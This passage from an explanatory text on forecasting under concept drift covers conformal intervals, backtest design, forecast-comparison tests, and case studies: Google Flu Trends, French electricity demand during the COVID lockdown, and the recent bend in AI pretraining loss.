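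On real series, using enough errors mattered more than adaptation. Manokhin made 1,500 successive forecasts for each of three series and compared statsforecast's intervals with split conformal intervals that used all errors known at the time for each horizon. The point forecasts were the same. The table gives coverage of 90% intervals, with median width in brackets:

| Series | Two past errors | Ten past errors | All known errors |
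|---|---|---|---|
| US daily births | 61.1% (518) | 80.8% (890) | 91.0% (1,234) |
| Saugeen River flow | 66.0% (10.7) | 79.2% (29.0) | 91.3% (74.8) |
| Electricity demand in Victoria | 64.7% (1,015) | 82.4% (1,839) | 90.8% (2,393) |

Ten errors should be enough for a 90% interval only if the half-width equals the largest error, but statsforecast interpolates to a value just above the second largest. Using only the latest 200 errors for each horizon gave coverage of 88.4% to 89.6%. AcMCP, which adjusts its half-widths after each outcome, also covered about 90% when run without the component that forecasts errors, but its intervals were 1.6 to 3 times as wide. Three series are a small sample. Manokhin also wrote the package that produced the intervals in the last column.

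*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared 90% prediction intervals for the next twelve months on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, using automatic ARIMA forecasts. Adaptive conformal inference, split conformal prediction with separate errors for each horizon, and ARIMA's own normal-distribution intervals reached 90% coverage, but EnbPI and statsforecast's conformal intervals did not.

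Sabashvili ranked the methods by the *Winkler score*, which for a 90% interval is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Split conformal prediction ranked first, ARIMA's own intervals second and adaptive inference third. Sabashvili kept the default settings and did not separate drifting series from stable ones, so the ranking mostly reflects ordinary conditions, in which adaptation widens intervals without improving coverage.

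## Backtests with few distinct periods, and systems that failed

Most months in a test like Sabashvili's are ordinary. Forecasters usually run a *backtest* to learn how a method behaves when conditions change. A backtest replays the past and forecasts each period using only earlier data. But a short record contains few changes, so a backtest with thousands of forecasts may include only one or two relevant changes.

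### Replaying the past in order

The standard backtest is *rolling-origin evaluation*:

1. Choose a first forecast origin that leaves enough data to fit the model.
2. Fit the model to the data up to that origin, and use only those data to choose its window, inputs and penalty.
3. Forecast the horizons of interest and score the forecasts against the outcomes.
4. Move the origin forward and repeat until the record ends.

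The estimation window can have a fixed length or grow with each forecast origin. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a growing window to compare eight curves for the progress of AI benchmark scores. It gave each curve at least four or five data points to start with, then mainly compared the errors over the next six months.

Suppose the shop's manager starts the backtest at month 24. Forecasting one month ahead gives 16 forecasts, for months 25 to 40. Forecasting twelve months ahead gives only five, made in months 24 to 28 for months 36 to 40. All five are made before the jump and predict months after it, so the same jump makes every forecast from past averages about 20 units too low.

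A replay must also use only what the forecaster could have known at the time. Updating on outcomes that had not yet arrived or testing a pretrained model on its own training data breaks this rule. Using today's revised economic output figures in a forecast dated 2008 is a subtler violation.

### Why shuffling misleads

Ordinary cross-validation divides the observations into groups at random and predicts each group from the others. With a monthly time series, the model then trains on months before and after the one it predicts. If sales follow a random walk with a step variance of $v$, estimating a held-out month as the average of its two neighbours gives an error variance of $v/2$. A forecast twelve months ahead has an error variance of $12v$, which is 24 times as large.

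Shuffling also estimates the error for a typical month in the record, but the forecaster needs the error for the next month. If the manager hides each of the shop's 40 months in turn and predicts it with the average of the other 39, the expected squared error is 191. The same method's expected squared error for month 41 is 298.5, because month 41 belongs to the new market and only 12 of the 40 hidden months do.

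Shuffled cross-validation tests on every observation, which is valuable in a short record. Christoph Bergmeir, Rob Hyndman and Bonsoo Koo showed in 2018 that it is valid for autoregressive models of stationary series if the model's errors are uncorrelated. Their result does not apply to drifting data, which are not stationary.

### One or two recessions

Ten years of daily market data contain about 2,500 observations but few, if any, recessions. The committee that dates US recessions lists three since 2000: March to November 2001, December 2007 to June 2009, and February to April 2020. A backtest from 2000 to 2009 contains two recessions, a backtest from 2011 to 2020 contains one two-month recession, and a backtest from 2010 to 2019 contains none.

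The days within a recession share its causes, so hundreds of good forecasts in 2008 may all have the same explanation. A cautious test treats each recession as one observation. With two observations, the 5% critical value of a t-test is 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. If a method reduced the error by 10% in one recession, it would have to reduce it by between 8.5% and 11.7% in the other for the result to be significant. With one recession, the forecaster can't estimate the variation between recessions. The finding by Capponi and colleagues that long windows did badly in 1990 but well in 2001 rests on one recession of each kind.

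Adding older data or data from other countries increases the number of recessions in a backtest. But older recessions come from economies that worked differently, and recessions in several countries often have a common cause.

### The best of a hundred backtests

Forecasters rarely test only one method. Suppose 100 forecasters have no skill, so that each one's test statistic against a baseline is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The probability that all $N$ statistics stay below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^N$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that one of them does. The expected value of the largest follows from this:

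| Forecasters tried | Expected best statistic | Best statistic needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.57 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.88 |

The best of 100 forecasters without skill has a test statistic of about 2.5 on average, which would look convincing if it were the only one reported. For an investment strategy tested over ten years, that is an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8. If the candidates are variants of one model, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two statistics, the expected highest statistic falls to 1.8. A reader can't make either adjustment without knowing how many methods the forecaster tried and dropped.

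The problem is worse when there are few distinct periods. If forecasters without skill have an even chance of beating the baseline in any one recession, about 25 out of 100 will beat it in both of two recessions. The chance that at least one of the 100 beats it every time falls to about 5% only after eleven recessions, which is how many the United States had between 1953 and 2020.

Forecasters can reserve the last part of the record and test only the chosen method on it, but that part may not contain a recession. Epoch AI chose its six-month horizon in advance to limit selection, and it checked whether dropping any single data point changed the winner. On three of its four measures, the best curve used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch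 AI concluded that progress had sped up but could not give a precise growth rate.

Rolling origins also don't prevent researchers from using hindsight to choose the candidates. One of Epoch AI's tests starts in June 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. A forecaster at that time would have had no reason to include the winning curve.

### Comparing two forecasts

The usual test of whether one forecast is more accurate than another is by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, who published it in 1995. For each date, it takes the difference in loss between the two forecasts, $d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t})$. It then divides the average difference over $n$ dates by its standard error:

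$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\big(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\big)/n}}.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_k$ is the estimated covariance between loss differences $k$ steps apart. The formula sums these covariances because the errors of forecasts $h$ steps ahead overlap. If both forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples. The test works with any loss and doesn't require knowing how either forecast was produced.

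In small samples, it finds differences too often. With 12 one-step forecasts and independent, normally distributed loss differences, a nominal 5% test rejects equal accuracy about 9% of the time. The statisticians David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997. It multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with a t-distribution. For 40 forecasts made twelve months ahead, the factor is 0.71. The denominator then depends on 11 covariances estimated from 40 numbers, and the estimated variance can even be negative. For the shop's five forecasts at that horizon, the forecaster can't compute it, because no two of them are more than four months apart.

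The test also assumes that the loss differences are stationary, and drift often violates this assumption. In the earlier comparison of persistence with a fixed forecast of 100, persistence did worse up to and including the month of the shop's jump and better afterwards. Over months 2 to 40, the average difference in expected squared error is only 13, and the statistic would typically be about 0.2. The test would find no significant difference between two methods whose errors differ greatly in each regime.

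### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this share with a one- to two-week delay, while Google could count searches immediately. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 observations and kept 45 terms. The observations covered nine regions and only four winters, so any term that people search for more often in winter had a good chance of fitting.

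The first version of Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak of spring 2009, and Google revised it. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the revised version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In early 2013 its estimate was more than twice the CDC's. A simple model using only the CDC's older figures and the season had a mean absolute error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Flu Trends. Combining that model with Flu Trends reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data did contain useful information.

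Researchers have proposed three explanations for the errors:

- **Winter terms.** Some terms may have tracked winter instead of flu. This fits the failure in 2009, when the flu came in spring.
- **Media coverage.** Alarming news about the 2012–13 season may have led healthy people to search for flu. Google favoured this explanation. Lazer and colleagues accept that it may have contributed, but it can't explain overestimates that lasted more than two years.
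- **Changes to the search engine.** Google began suggesting related searches in 2011 and showing possible diagnoses for symptoms in 2012. Both could increase flu searches without more flu. Lazer and colleagues consider this the more likely cause of the long overestimate.

The last two are examples of concept drift, a change in the relationship between searches and illness. The winter-terms explanation does not depend on drift, because a rule based on winter was wrong from the start. Outsiders could not fully separate the explanations because Google did not publish the complete list of search terms.

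The errors in Google Flu Trends persisted from week to week, so an intercept correction based on recent CDC figures would have removed much of the bias. Google added CDC data to the model in 2014 and stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

### French electricity demand in lockdown

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, studied a sudden break with a known date. They forecast half-hourly national electricity demand with models fitted to data from January 2012 to August 2019. Their main model was a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which adds up smooth effects of temperature, time of year and other inputs, including demand one day and one week earlier.

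When the lockdown began in March 2020, demand fell and the daily pattern on weekdays came to resemble a Saturday's. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual demand:

| Forecast | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| GAM | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| GAM with ARIMA correction | 1.34 | 4.28 | 2.65 |
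| GAM with exponential discounting | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
| GAM with Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| GAM with Kalman filter and a break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| GAM treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted mix of all forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The GAM's error more than tripled, even though it received recent demand as an input. It kept predicting too much demand because it had learned how working days normally follow weekends.

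The *Kalman filter* freezes the GAM's effects but rescales each one as data arrive. This leaves only ten coefficients to track, so a few days of data can change them. Like recursive least squares, it adjusts the coefficients more when they are more uncertain. In the version with a break, Obst and colleagues raised that uncertainty sharply at the start of the lockdown. This reduced the first month's error from 4.81% to 2.79% for a filter that otherwise assumes constant coefficients. The lockdown's date was public, so the forecaster did not need to detect the break. The forgetting factor for exponential discounting came from a calm year before the lockdown, which probably made that method adapt too slowly.

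Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues also transferred the changes in an Italian model to the French one. On the first two days, the transferred model had a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the Kalman filter with a break and 3,005 for the plain GAM. The transfer soon stopped helping because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. In the last period, the transferred model's average error was 6.09%, almost twice the plain GAM's.

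Forecasts that treated every day as a Saturday were poor on their own, but they were too low while the others were too high. Adding them to the mix of forecasts reduced its first-month error from 3.01% to 2.54%. Obst and colleagues added these forecasts partly because they had already seen the lockdown's daily patterns, so some of the gain comes from hindsight. They also used observed temperatures, whereas an operator would have had only temperature forecasts.

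The adaptive models nearly recovered their earlier accuracy in the second period, though in the first month even the best mix had about twice its normal error. Obst and colleagues did not test persistence or seasonal-naive forecasts. Their closest model to a simple baseline was ARIMA, which extrapolates from past demand and did worse than the unadapted GAM in all three periods. All these comparisons come from one lockdown.

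### The trend in AI pretraining loss

The record of AI pretraining loss is much shorter. Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

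*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to these data. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

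Extending the old line from February to mid-November would have given a predicted fall of about 0.017. The new line falls by 0.117 over the same period, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Persistence, which predicts no fall, would have had an error of 0.117, only slightly larger than the old trend's 0.100. The models gave correct tokens about 11% more probability than the old trend implied.

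How many later models are needed to establish the change depends on the claim. A single model far below the old line can show that the line no longer fits, if earlier models stayed close to it. Establishing a new slope takes more models, because the second line adds two unknowns, its slope and the date of the break. A line can usually be made to fit two later models exactly, so testing it takes at least a third. The length of the earlier record matters too. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the WeirdML benchmark, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a break.

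OpenAI's releases show the risk of acting on one model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. In early 2025, GPT-4.5 could have looked like the start of a steeper trend, but the next models returned to the old level. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3, and only models after GPT-5.5 clearly beat GPT-4.5. Most of the evidence for the new slope comes from these few models.

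The forecast for next year depends on the cause. The pseudonymous forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and computing power at once. The loss will fall by about 0.02 next year if that catch-up is complete and the old rate returns, or by 0.16 if the new rate lasts. The average rate over the whole record, including the stall and the catch-up, is about 0.045 a year.

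Anthropic's loss curve, published in December by Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers a partial check on the catch-up explanation. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before. The catch-up explanation predicts a smaller bend where there was no stall. METR now puts OpenAI's speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The ratio is sensitive because the old slope was so close to zero, and an old slope of 0.039 instead of 0.022 would reduce it to four.

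Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. The newer method produces fewer tokens, each harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the bend. Another objection is that recent models train on more code, which would make them look better than they are on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that losses on code, web text and other data were strongly correlated across 19 models with public parameters. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's models may differ.

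The loss is also only one measure of progress. Techkoll reports that Epoch AI's and METR's indices of model capability show no matching break in 2026. Epoch AI's index had already begun rising faster with the reasoning models of 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Kaplan notes that the loss doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. A forecaster who used the loss to predict capability would have missed the acceleration in 2024 and expected one in 2026 that the indices don't show.

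Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the amount of computation used in training. If the old and new models lie on one curve, the change is an input shift: OpenAI used more computation, and the relationship between computation and loss stayed the same. If the new models lie below the old curve, that relationship has changed.
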